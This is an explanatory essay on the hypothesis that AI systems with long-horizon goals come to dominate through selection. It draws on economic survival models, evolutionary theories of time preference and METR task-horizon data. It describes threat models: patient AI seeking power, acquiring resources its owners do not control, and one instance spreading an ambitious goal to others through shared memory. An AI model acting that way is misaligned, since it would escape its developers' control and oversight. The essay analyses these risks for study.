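# Selection for Patience Among AI Systems: Whether Long-Horizon Goals Come to Dominate

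## The argument that patient AI systems come to dominate

An AI system's goals can concern the next few minutes or the next few centuries. According to the hypothesis of selection for patience, if a population contains both kinds of system, those with distant goals end up with most of the resources and influence, even if they start out as a small minority. Patience means giving outcomes far in the future nearly as much weight as outcomes now. Economists and machine-learning researchers express it as a discount factor, the weight an agent gives the next period relative to this one. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a reward one year away counts for less than 3% of the same reward today, while with a factor of 0.9999 it counts for 96%.

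The hypothesis matters for catastrophic risk because an AI with a short horizon gains little from amassing power, since the benefits take time to arrive. If selection turned a short-sighted population into a patient one, the population would have a motive to seek power that most systems lack at the start.

### The premises and their sources

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems differ in goal horizon, meaning how far into the future the outcomes lie that they care about.
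2. The differences last, because a system keeps its goal horizon or passes it on to its copies and successors.
3. Systems that care about later outcomes save more, invest more and take more trouble to protect themselves.
4. These habits raise their influence share, the fraction of all resources or decisions that their type holds.
5. Nothing offsets the gain.

If all five hold, patient systems eventually dominate the population, even if nearly all systems were short-sighted at first. This doesn't require any individual system to become more patient. The mix changes through selection, which here means only that some types grow, survive or get copied more than others.

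Christiano (2013) gave an early version of the argument in *Why might the future be good?*, a blog post about humanity's prospects in general. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he wrote. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually accumulate much of the wealth, which resembles what Frank Ramsey conjectured about patient households in 1928. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence for that, while others use theirs to win today. Christiano called this dynamic one of the most solid features of an uncertain future, and inferred that the future would be fairly altruistic. He added that the argument depends on selection working efficiently, and that he would not be too surprised if obstacles to this lasted indefinitely.

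The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in *Long Views Are Coming*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. If competition among nations, cities, firms, families and other units goes on for long enough, he expects it to produce units that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and he expects those units to win. But he admits that although organisms, genes and cultures have long competed to control the distant future, almost all the behaviour this has produced is short-term. Predators plan one stretch of a chase. It took a lot of cultural selection for farmers to learn to plan a year ahead and keep grain for spring. Modern organisations manage modest plans over a few years and do badly beyond that.

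If so much competition has produced so little foresight, then either patience is less of an advantage than the argument requires or something has kept selection from acting on it. Christiano thinks it is the second, and names two obstacles. Animals mostly do not choose actions by reasoning back from a distant result, so evolution acted on drives and habits that happen to lead to food and offspring. Humans can also make only what he calls very lossy copies of themselves. Children grow up with their own values, and a foundation has to hire staff whose values pull it back towards those of everyone else. A machine that reasons from goals to actions, and that can specify the goals of its successor, would face neither obstacle.

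Carl Shulman made a related point about copying on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). Digital systems can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes real mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. So premise 2 looks easier to satisfy for AI than for people, at least where a system copies itself or designs its own successor. Today developers do most of this copying and designing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe AI lineages (a system together with its copies and descendants) that replicate through deployment and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and vary through training. A faithful copy of a model's weights preserves its goals, but a new training run may not, and the argument holds only if the goal horizon survives both.

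Premise 3 has the most intuitive support. *Why might general intelligences have long term goals* illustrates it with an apple. Someone who wants to bite the apple in their hand now needs no resources or strategy, but someone who wants to bite it in a trillion years has to protect both themselves and the apple from competitors, accidents and decay. Almost any quantity of resources would help with that.

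A patient agent may also have to give up very little to keep up with less patient rivals. Shulman imagined two civilisations colonising space side by side. One, the Locusts, wants only to spread as fast as possible. The other wants to fill the stars with happy lives, and it can nearly match the Locusts by first spreading at almost full speed and creating the happy lives only after it reaches the farthest galaxies. In a comment under the post, Hanson agreed that this could work but said it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

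The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. Hanson comes close to asserting it in *On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias, where he argues that continued evolution will shape the values of our descendants, biological or artificial, in whatever environment they live. He thinks the only way to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. But more ordinary pressures could offset selection for patience. A system that reserves effort for its own future has less to devote to its current task, and a developer who compares it on that task with a system that doesn't will keep the other one.

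### Three things people call a long horizon

In Hanson's argument, the agents that come to dominate must both care about the distant future and be able to plan for it. Writing on AI also uses "long horizon" to mean the length of the tasks a system can complete. Most of the available measurements are of task length, while the argument is about how far ahead a system's goals extend.

The evaluation group METR publishes the best-known of these. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The November 2026 update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant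 model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

None of this shows what GPT-6 Astra cares about, or how far into the future. METR describes the number as a measure of difficulty, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A model could do a week's worth of expert work in an afternoon with no goal beyond passing the tests at the end. The figure also varies more from one subject to another than a model's concern for the future probably would. One of the measure's designers, in a note for METR (2026), reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, mainly because of poor perception, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon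 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A chess program can have planning ability without the other two. It can search many moves ahead with great accuracy, but its goal extends no further than checkmate, and it cannot do an hour of office work.

*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) provides a good example of a long goal horizon without the planning to match. Its simulated agents learned by trial and error to live off plants. In some settings they discovered a kind of farming: they pulled out a weed that competed with a rewarding plant and cultivated that plant near water. In one setting where wild food was scarce, agents failed to discover farming because their discount factor gave too little weight to later rewards, which supports premise 3 on a small scale. But where wild food was plentiful, agents hardly ever discovered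 farming even with a discount factor of 0.999, although it could have earned them more reward. They gave later rewards plenty of weight but didn't find the way to get them. The paper describes farming as requiring a "cognitive ability" to decide on long-term predictions, but this conflates how well an agent predicts later rewards with how much weight it gives them, which is all the discount factor sets.

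Hanson's own machine-learning example shows how the confusion can mislead. He notes that designers select game-playing systems for the result at the end of the game, but the systems mostly achieve it by reacting to the current situation. Similarly, a population of AI systems could come to consist of types that save resources and protect themselves out of trained habit, with no concern for the future. Their influence would grow as premise 4 describes, but the risk depends on whether they would also have a reason to seize power for some later purpose.

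### Three channels of selection

Patience could raise a type's influence share in several ways, and it does not pay equally well in all of them.

Owning and reinvesting resources is the channel closest to Christiano's investors. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a small artificial economy in which AI agents earn wealth by helping to solve problems. Agents that accumulate wealth survive longer and are more likely to seed new, mutated agents, which is the feedback from wealth to offspring that premise 4 requires. In one run, the family of agents that executed steps grew many generations deep because its members were repeatedly on the paths that ended in a reward, while the planners and literature-searchers left comparatively few descendants. Selection in that run favoured closeness to the reward among agents with different roles in a workflow, so the result does not show how agents with different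 goal horizons would fare. Also, where a firm keeps what its AI earns, the rate of reinvestment depends on the firm's patience.

Developers and users drive another channel when they choose which systems to run, copy and build on. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), traces the loop: a customer who prefers OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's brings OpenAI revenue, OpenAI produces more of what sells, and the choice may sway other customers too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this kind of imitation with 512 users, each running an AI assistant. A user looks at a random peer and copies that peer's choice of model and instructions with a probability that rises with the gap in payoff. In the standard form of this rule the probability is

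$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the peer's payoff minus the user's own and $\beta$ sets how strongly success sways the choice. At the paper's value of $\beta = 1$, a peer who is one unit ahead gets copied 73% of the time, and a peer who is level gets copied half the time.

In that model, each assistant plays only four games in a round, so a habit whose gains come later doesn't count in its favour when users compare results. Real customers and developers also judge on fairly recent performance, and a patient system whose investments had not yet produced benefits would look mediocre to them. The model's population never settles on a single type. New variants keep appearing, and the mix fluctuates around a stable region. Selection by imitation may therefore leave a persistent minority of short-sighted systems even where it favours patience.

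Goals can also pass from one running system to another without a change of ownership or a new model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is mainly about systems that want the things that get them selected, such as reward on the current task. It warns that these motivations may be unstable. If one deployed instance adopts an ambitious long-term goal, it might spread that goal to other instances through persistent memory, shared context or online learning (training that continues while the system is in use). Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls such spread the most plausible near-term route to AI systems that consistently work against their developers. Patience has an advantage here that doesn't depend on saving. Unlike an instance that wants a good score on its present task, an instance that wants something to be true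 next year has a reason to recruit other instances, since it may not be running by then. This channel could also work far faster than the others, because text in a shared memory can reach many instances within hours.

### How long it takes

Suppose patient systems hold a share $s$ of all resources, and that their holdings grow faster than everyone else's by a gap $g$ per year. The ratio of patient to impatient holdings starts at $s/(1-s)$ and after $t$ years has grown by a factor of $e^{gt}$. Patient systems hold half of everything when the ratio reaches 1, which happens at

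$$t = \frac{\ln\left((1-s)/s\right)}{g}$$

For a starting share of 1%, the numerator is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. Reaching half then takes 230 years if the gap is 2 percentage points a year, and 23 years if it is 20 points. Going from half to 99% takes equally long.

| Starting share | Gap of 0.5 points a year | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 439 years | 110 years | 11 years |
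| 1% | 919 years | 230 years | 23 years |
| 0.01% | 1,842 years | 461 years | 46 years |
| One in a million | 2,763 years | 691 years | 69 years |

The starting share has little effect on the wait. Making the patient minority ten thousand times smaller, from 1% to one in a million, only triples it. So the fact that hardly any AI systems have long-term goals today is a weak objection, provided that some do. The size of the gap has a larger effect, since a gap one-tenth as large makes the wait ten times as long.

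If patient and impatient types earn the same return on what they own, the gap between their growth rates equals the difference in the share of their holdings they spend each year. With a 5% return, a patient type that spends 1% of its holdings a year grows at 4%, and an impatient type that spends 3% grows at 2%, which is the 2-point case. As long as the impatient type spends no more than its income, the gap cannot exceed the rate of return, because the patient type cannot spend less than nothing. A 20-point gap would need returns of at least 20% a year, rivals that spend down their capital, or some advantage other than thrift.

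Lo and Zhao reach the same expression for competing AI lineages in a model that includes chance. When a faster-growing type starts out behind, the expected time for it to catch up is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its growth advantage. They warn that this can be slow. In three simulated cases where the trait under selection was behaviour that helps humans, the median time for a population to get close to its long-run mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. The time in years depends on how quickly AI systems are copied. A type that starts at 1% of the population and has a 2% growth advantage per round of copying needs about 230 rounds to reach half. That is 19 years if a round takes a month and under four and a half years if it takes a week.

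The outcome therefore depends on the gap multiplied by the time available. From a starting share of 1%, that product has to reach 4.6. Hanson stresses the role of time in Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Competitive*, noting that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will very likely survive the next year but is less likely to last for decades. In Shulman's example of space colonisers, the time is too short for a tiny gap to matter. If carrying instructions for a later purpose slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, which is negligible compared with the effects of ordinary accidents on the journey. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before such a small handicap can affect the result.

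For AI, the time available for compounding may be much shorter than that. Over ten years, a gap of 2 points would raise patient systems' share of resources from 1% to 1.2%, and a gap of 20 points would raise it to 7%. Models are also replaced quickly. METR added measurements for four successive OpenAI models between November 2025 and April 2026, and a goal would have to carry over through every such replacement for its advantage to compound for 23 years.

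## Economic models of patient and impatient owners

Economists have studied the step from patience to a growing share of resources mostly for people who own wealth and choose how much of it to spend. In the simplest model, an owner earns a constant return $r$ on its wealth and chooses its spending $c(t)$ over an endless future so as to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\ln c(t)\,dt$$

The discount rate $\rho$ is the yearly rate at which the owner's concern for the future fades. Because utility is logarithmic, a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to the owner at any level of spending. Under the best plan, spending grows at $r-\rho$ a year. This plan costs $c(0)/\rho$ in today's money, which must equal the owner's wealth, so the owner spends a fraction $\rho$ of its wealth each year. Its wealth then grows at $r-\rho$ a year.

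If a patient owner has a discount rate of 1% and an impatient owner has a rate of 5%, then at a return of 3% the patient owner's wealth grows by 2% a year and the impatient owner's shrinks by 2%. Their growth rates differ by 4 percentage points at any return, so a patient owner who starts with 1% of all wealth holds half of it after about 115 years.

Those are roughly human discount rates. An AI system that cared only about the near future might discount far more steeply, and would then spend any wealth it owned far faster. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, it would spend about 1% of its wealth every day. A rival with a daily factor of 0.9999 would go from 1% of their combined wealth to half in about 15 months. So the model predicts slow selection between moderately and very patient owners, but quick selection against owners who discount this steeply.

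The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A more general utility function has a curvature $\theta$, which measures how much the owner dislikes uneven spending over time (the logarithm is the case $\theta=1$). Wealth then grows at $(r-\rho)/\theta$. If both owners have $\theta=2$, the gap between their growth rates halves and the wait doubles to 230 years. If the more patient owner has a higher $\theta$, its wealth can grow more slowly because it is less willing to postpone spending. At a return of 6%, the wealth of an owner with $\rho=1\%$ and $\theta=4$ grows at 1.25% a year, while that of an owner with $\rho=2\%$ and $\theta=1$ grows at 4%.

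In these models, an owner's wealth depends on how they save and invest, whatever their reasons. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes traders who follow rules for how much to save and what to buy. A trader who saves at the highest rate and divides those savings among possible events in proportion to the events' true probabilities eventually holds all the wealth, unless another trader's rule does equally well. The same would hold for AI systems that save out of trained habit.

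### Ramsey's conjecture

The return on capital is unlikely to stay constant while patient owners accumulate it for centuries, since each extra machine or building normally adds less to output than the one before. The mathematician Frank Ramsey considered this case in 1928 and conjectured that society would divide into two classes, with the thrifty owning the capital and the improvident living at subsistence level. According to *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019), Robert Becker confirmed the conjecture in 1980 for a model in which time passes in separate periods, and Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger confirmed it in 2013 for continuous time, which Ramsey had used.

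The model has a fixed number of households that live forever, which economists usually read as families that care about their descendants. Each has its own constant discount rate. All of them work for wages, all can save, and none can borrow against future wages. Competitive firms hire the workers and rent the capital. The economy comes to rest when

$$f'(K)-\delta=\rho_{\min}$$

where $f'(K)$ is the extra output from one more unit of capital, $\delta$ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest discount rate of any household. As long as the return after wear and tear exceeds $\rho_{\min}$, the most patient household keeps saving, and its saving pushes the return down. Once the two are equal, that household is content to hold its wealth constant. Everyone else now faces a return below their own discount rate and prefers to run their wealth down. With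 discount rates of 1% and 5%, the return settles at 1%.

Becker found this resting point. Mitra and Sorger proved that the continuous-time economy always reaches it, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. In the earlier model, the impatient owner's wealth never reaches zero, because that owner lives off its wealth and spends a fixed fraction of it. A household with wages can plan to use up its savings by a certain date and live on its wages after that.

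The conjecture can fail when time passes in separate periods. Total capital can overshoot its resting point, and the economy may alternate between periods of plentiful capital, with high wages and low returns, and periods of scarce capital, with low wages and high returns. In a high-wage period, even an impatient household has reason to save, because its wages are about to fall and the return on capital is about to rise, so it can go on acquiring capital however long the economy runs. These swings occur only if extra capital sometimes reduces the total income of capital owners, which does not happen if machines can replace labour easily enough. In continuous time, the capital stock changes smoothly, so it cannot jump past its resting point.

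Even where the conjecture holds, the household that owns all the capital receives only part of the income. Suppose there are 100 equally productive households, one of them more patient than the rest, and a third of all income goes to capital. The patient household ends up with about 34% of total income, and the other 99 share the remaining 66%. Each of them is poor by comparison, but together they still do most of the buying. This result depends on the ban on borrowing. If households could borrow against their future wages, the impatient ones would do so, and in the long run nearly all their wages would go to creditors.

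AI systems today don't own anything, so Ramsey's model applies to the firms and investors who own them. A patient investor and an impatient one may well run the same AI system. Under this model, a patient AI could gain only by persuading its owner to save more, or by acquiring resources that the owner doesn't control.

If AI systems could keep their earnings, the impatient ones would still have an income after the patient ones owned all the capital, but it might be small. Anyone who can run another copy of a system has reason to do so as long as its work sells for more than it costs to run, and this competition pushes its pay down towards that cost. Automation may also change how much income goes to labour. The model assumes a fixed set of households, but Bouché and Pakhnin show in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient agents can hold capital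 too when newcomers keep arriving with nothing.

### Patience against accuracy

Ramsey's households know the future. When the future is uncertain, a patient owner can still lose its wealth by betting badly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that when markets are complete, discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives. Markets are complete when traders can buy, for every possible event, a claim that pays out only if that event happens. Attitudes to risk affect how much a trader bets but not who survives.

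For the case where each period's event is an independent draw, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give every trader $i$ a survival index:

$$s_i=\ln\beta_i-\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_{i,k}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor, $p_k$ is the true probability of event $k$, and $q_{i,k}$ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the believed ones. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that its consumption tends to zero.

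The proof compares how much two traders would value a little more consumption. In a complete market both face the same price for consumption at date $t$ after a given history of events $h$. Each buys until its marginal utility (the value of one more unit), weighted by its discounting and by the probability it gave to that history, is proportional to the price. So

$$\frac{u_1'(c_1)}{u_2'(c_2)}=\kappa\left(\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\right)^{t}\frac{q_2(h)}{q_1(h)}$$

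where $\kappa$ is a constant that reflects their starting wealth. Take logarithms, divide by $t$, and the right-hand side approaches $s_2-s_1$ as the events average out. If the second trader has the higher index, the first trader's marginal utility grows without limit relative to the second's. Total resources are bounded, so this can happen only if the first trader's consumption shrinks towards nothing.

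A patient trader with a discount factor of 0.99 has an advantage of $\ln(0.99/0.95)$, or about 0.041 per period, over an impatient trader with a discount factor of 0.95, but it loses almost all of that advantage if it believes a fair coin lands heads 64% of the time. Suppose both traders have logarithmic utility and the market prices the coin correctly. The patient trader saves 99% of its wealth each period and bets 64% of its savings on heads and the rest on tails, which multiplies the savings by 1.28 after heads and 0.72 after tails. After one of each, it has 90.33% of its initial wealth. The impatient trader saves only 95% each period but splits its bets evenly, so it loses nothing on the coin and has 90.25% left.

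| Patient trader's belief that a fair coin lands heads | Loss per toss | Discount factor at which an accurate rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.985 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.970 |
| 64% | 0.041 | 0.950 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 0.907 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.792 |

So a trader who is persistently wrong can still survive by being patient. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 who believes heads has a 60% chance drives out an accurate trader with a factor of 0.95, and the price of a bet on heads then settles at 60 cents on the dollar. If the two traders' indexes are equal, neither disappears, and they repeatedly take turns holding nearly all the wealth.

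An AI system that learned from experience would stop believing in a 64% coin. Blume and Easley also consider traders who are unsure of the true probabilities and update by Bayes' rule. Traders with more unknowns to estimate learn more slowly, which is enough to eliminate them when all traders are equally patient. But the disadvantage of slow learning grows only with the logarithm of time. Over the first 1,000 periods, each extra unknown sets a trader back roughly 3.5 on the same scale, while a discount factor of 0.99 rather than 0.95 gains about 41. Patience therefore decides the outcome among traders who all eventually learn the truth, which is good support for premise 4 where the conditions hold.

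The conditions are demanding. The traders must live forever, and their number must be fixed. Each must have a constant discount factor and find consuming nothing intolerable. Total resources must neither grow without limit nor shrink to zero. Every risk must also be tradable, whereas an AI system today has no market in which to insure itself against its developer replacing it.

### When a less patient or less accurate owner survives

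If some bets are unavailable, accurate traders can't always profit from the mistakes of others. Blume and Easley built an example in which two equally patient traders buy a single asset from a third. One buyer knows that the asset doubles the money invested in it each period, while the other wrongly believes that it triples the money. Both have utility functions that make them save more when they expect higher returns, so the accurate buyer saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. They start with equal wealth, but after nine periods the accurate buyer has 2.5% of their combined wealth. In a complete market, it could have profited by betting against the optimist.

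Optimism has the same effect in this example as patience would. If a population of AI systems saved heavily, the cause might therefore be a mistaken belief about returns rather than an unusual concern for the future. A patient trader with correct beliefs can also disappear from such markets. Blume and Easley cite an example of this by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, in which the market has money and one risky asset.

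In work that Blume and Easley summarise, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends will almost surely go bankrupt in finite time. It pays out everything above a certain level of reserves, and eventually a run of losses exhausts those reserves. Firms that retain more than their owners would want have some chance of surviving forever. If firms own the AI systems and keep the earnings, selection among firms may favour those that retain more than even patient owners would choose.

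Discount rates may also change with wealth. In 1984, Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey analysed a model in which households grow more patient as they get poorer. A household that loses wealth therefore saves more, which stops its wealth from shrinking further. Suppose one type's discount rate rises linearly from 1% when it owns almost nothing to 5% when it owns everything, while another type's rises in the same way from 2% to 6%. Their rates are equal, at 3.5%, when the first type holds 62.5% of the wealth, so the more patient type ends up with most of the wealth but never all of it.

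The opposite could just as well be true. Hayashi cites evidence that richer people are more patient, and studies households that can pay to become more patient, for instance through education. Society again splits in two, as households that start with enough wealth and patience invest in more of both, while the rest let their patience decay and perish economically. The model assumes that utility is positive, so discounting the future less raises a household's total utility. If utility were negative, a household might prefer to become more impatient. Whether patience comes to dominate among AI lineages depends heavily on whether systems that gain resources use them to make their successors more patient, and none of these models can settle that.

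A further objection comes from how economists represent attitudes to risk. Standard utility functions use one number for both an owner's dislike of risk and its dislike of uneven spending over time. Recursive preferences separate the two. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) studies two equally patient types with such preferences who disagree about economic growth. For many plausible settings, both types survive indefinitely, or the more mistaken one takes over. As one type becomes negligible, prices come to reflect the other's beliefs, so the shrinking type sees assets as underpriced and expects high returns. If it is willing enough to postpone spending, it saves more, which lets it "outsave" its extinction, in the words of an earlier draft (Borovička, 2013).

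QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on the paper, shows that both types of owner can survive only if risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. That elasticity measures how readily an owner postpones spending when returns rise. Ordinary utility functions make risk aversion equal to that inverse, so both types never survive in models that use them.

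Borovička's types are equally patient, so the result leaves open whether this kind of saving could also keep an impatient type in the market. A rough extension of the lecture's formulas suggests that it could if the type is only slightly impatient, but that it would offer little help to a very impatient one. The calculation assumes risk aversion of 10, an elasticity of 1.5, and bets on something that doesn't affect total output. A shrinking owner who wrongly believes that its bets offer a Sharpe ratio (expected gain divided by volatility) of 0.5 a year gains half a percentage point of growth a year on an accurate rival. That offsets about a third of a point of extra impatience. To offset a discount rate 4 points higher, the owner would have to believe in a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, several times what stock markets have historically offered.

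The assumption that resources are bounded also matters, particularly here, because many people expect AI to speed up economic growth. If the economy grows at a rate $g$, Blume and Easley's index gains an extra term, which for the utility functions above is $(1-\theta)g$. The owner who survives is then the one with the lowest value of $\rho+\theta g$, plus any loss from wrong beliefs. This sum is the return an owner needs for its spending to keep pace with the economy. At 3% growth, an owner with $\rho=1\%$ and $\theta=3$ needs a return of 10%. An owner with $\rho=3\%$ and $\theta=1$ needs only 6%, so it keeps holding capital at returns that the more patient owner finds too low. Curvature matters more when growth is faster. At 20% growth, an extra 0.1 of curvature would cancel 2 percentage points of patience, compared with 0.3 at 3% growth. A boom would therefore favour owners who don't mind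 postponing nearly all their spending, who need not be the ones with the lowest discount rates.

### Speed and control over prices

Even when market selection works, it may take too long to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors with different beliefs about the economy's average growth. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose out, but in the calibrated model this selection is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate.

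A simple case shows why both are true. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility overestimates the annual return on shares by 2 percentage points, and shares have a volatility of 20%. The mistake lowers its growth rate by half of $(0.02/0.20)^2$, or half a percentage point a year. Relative to the wealth of an equally patient investor with accurate beliefs, its wealth falls by half in about 139 years. But if its discount rate is more than half a point lower than the accurate investor's, it gains on that investor despite never learning. So in ordinary investing, selection for patience can easily be stronger than selection for accurate beliefs, though both are slow.

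Accuracy matters more, relative to patience, for owners who bet often. A discount rate of a few per cent a year slows the growth of an owner's wealth by the same amount whether it trades once a year or once a second, but every bet is another chance to lose money by being wrong. If a trader bets on a fair coin once a day, 250 days a year, and believes that heads has a 50.9% chance, it loses about as much growth each year as it would by having an annual discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 (0.041 in log wealth). AI systems that placed thousands of bets a day would face strong selection for accuracy long before moderate differences in patience had any visible effect.

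Imitation could also work faster than both. Blume and Easley leave it out because they think that people in well-developed financial markets trade much faster than they learn from one another. They expect the opposite in slow markets, such as housing in the small city of Ithaca, New York. The market for AI systems may be closer to these slow markets. Developers can copy a successful design within months, and a 2-point difference in growth rates is hardly noticeable over so short a time.

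Holding wealth is also different from controlling prices, through which one owner's preferences affect everyone else's decisions. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) analyse two groups that have the same utility function but disagree about the future. If total resources are bounded, or if risk aversion stays bounded as people get richer, the group with better forecasts eventually dominates and sets prices. Otherwise the group with worse forecasts may survive, and it can keep influencing prices even as its share of consumption shrinks to zero. That influence depends on how much the share fluctuates. When a tiny share fluctuates sharply, the majority has to absorb the changes, and if the majority is sufficiently risk-averse, even small changes move prices.

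A group can also survive without influencing prices. Blume and Easley describe a result by Scott Condie about traders who judge each choice by the worst probabilities they consider possible. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, such traders can hold on to a safe income indefinitely. But they never trade, so the other traders set all the prices.

A patient owner affects other people's investment decisions through the interest rate, which determines how far ahead it pays to invest. In an economy with no growth and the two owners with discount rates of 1% and 5%, the interest rate is the average of their discount rates, weighted by how much each spends. When the patient owner has reached half of all wealth, it still does only a sixth of the spending, and the interest rate has fallen only from 5% to 4.3%. At 90% of the wealth, the rate is 2.4%. The patient owner could therefore hold most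 of the economy's wealth for decades while other people's investment decisions still largely reflected its rival's impatience.

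## What biology says about selection for patience

The economic models take each owner's discount rate as given and derive who ends up with the wealth. Evolutionary models of time preference derive the discount rate itself. They treat patience as an inherited trait and solve for the rate at which no mutation towards more or less patience could spread. In most of these models that rate is a few per cent a year, and it can be far higher in a fast-growing population. It would be zero if selection favoured patience without limit.

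### Why a later birth counts for less

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, begin with a simple case. An animal of age $a$ has $x_a$ offspring a year on average, and it survives each year with probability $S$. A type with this pattern of births ends up growing by a constant factor $\phi$ a year, which solves

$$\sum_a x_a\left(\frac{S}{\phi}\right)^a=1$$

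Selection favours the pattern of births with the highest $\phi$, the factor by which the population grows each year. If $S$ is the chance of surviving a year, each year of delay multiplies a birth's value to selection by $S/\phi$. The favoured discount rate is therefore $\ln\phi-\ln S$, the population's growth rate plus its death rate. An animal that delays a birth may die before having it. In a growing population, delay also reduces a birth's value because early offspring start reproducing sooner and a later birth adds a smaller fraction to the population.

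Suppose an AI system faces a 5% risk of destruction each year, in a population whose size stays constant. It can make ten copies of itself now, or invest for 20 years and then make 20. If it makes the ten copies now, it can expect them to have ten living descendants in 20 years, since each system in a constant population replaces itself on average. If it waits, it has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of surviving to make the 20 copies, so it can expect to make about seven. Waiting would be better only if it produced at least about 28 copies. If the population were instead growing by 2% a year, the ten early copies would have become about 15, and waiting would need to produce about 41.

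Under the formula, a safer world does not necessarily select for more patience. If the death rate falls and births stay the same, the growth rate rises by an equal amount and the discount rate does not change. The later effect depends on what eventually stops the growth. If crowding reduces births, the discount rate falls to match the lower death rate. If crowding raises deaths instead, the death rate climbs back to where it was and the discount rate stays the same. So for AI systems that compete for a limited supply of chips, greater safety would favour patience if the shortage kept new copies from starting, but not if every new copy displaced an old one.

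### Predicted rates for humans

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, predict the most patience. They study how much one generation saves for the next in a population that grows to the maximum its environment can sustain. Selection favours people who act as if they gave equal weight to every generation's welfare per head. These people save at the rate that gives the highest lasting level of consumption, which economists call the golden rule. According to Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, the implied discount rate equals the population's long-run growth rate, which Hansson and Stuart estimate from European data since 1500 to be between zero and a few per cent a year.

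The prediction depends on an unrealistic assumption about inheritance. As Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, points out, Hansson and Stuart treat parents and children as genetically identical, whereas a human child carries only half of each parent's genes. Rogers imagines a mother who gives something up so that her daughter will benefit one generation later, at the age the mother is now. A gene that makes the mother do this has only a 50% chance of being in the daughter, so it spreads only if the daughter gains at least twice what the mother loses. With a generation of $T$ years and population growth of $n$ a year, the discount rate is

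$$\frac{\ln 2}{T}+n$$

With a generation length of 28.9 years and no population growth, the discount rate comes to 2.4% a year. Mortality has surprisingly little effect on it. Rogers compares populations with life expectancies of about 20 and 80 years and gets nearly the same rates, because a population with high mortality must also have many children to maintain its size. Age matters more than mortality. A 20-year-old woman should discount a five-year delay at about 6% a year, and should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 roughly half as much as the same benefit now.

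Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, show that Rogers's figure of 2% doesn't follow. A 20-year-old mother can save for her newborn daughter's twentieth birthday, and a 30-year-old mother for her newborn's thirtieth. If the discount factor must be one half in both cases, the first requires an interest rate of 3.5% and the second a rate of 2.3%. No single rate satisfies both, so for most ages the best transfer of this kind is zero. Rogers also assigns the same value to all daughters of a given age, although a daughter who has inherited savings is more likely to survive than a sister who hasn't. But the underlying effect is real, and Robson and Szentes's own model also contains a factor of 2, because parents can't direct their savings to the children who carry the gene for saving.

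All of these rates are lower than those people seem to have. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates for modern subjects as high as 12 to 20% a year. Among hunter-gatherers, yearly mortality ranges from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, and the population barely grew over most of human evolution. Robson and Samuelson suggest that the missing factor is shared risk, such as droughts and epidemics that strike everyone at once. *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) gives an extreme case, a population in which each generation has either two children per person or none, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible histories, the population's size stays constant, but in any history where it survives, it has doubled every generation. Its members' patience can make a difference only in those histories.

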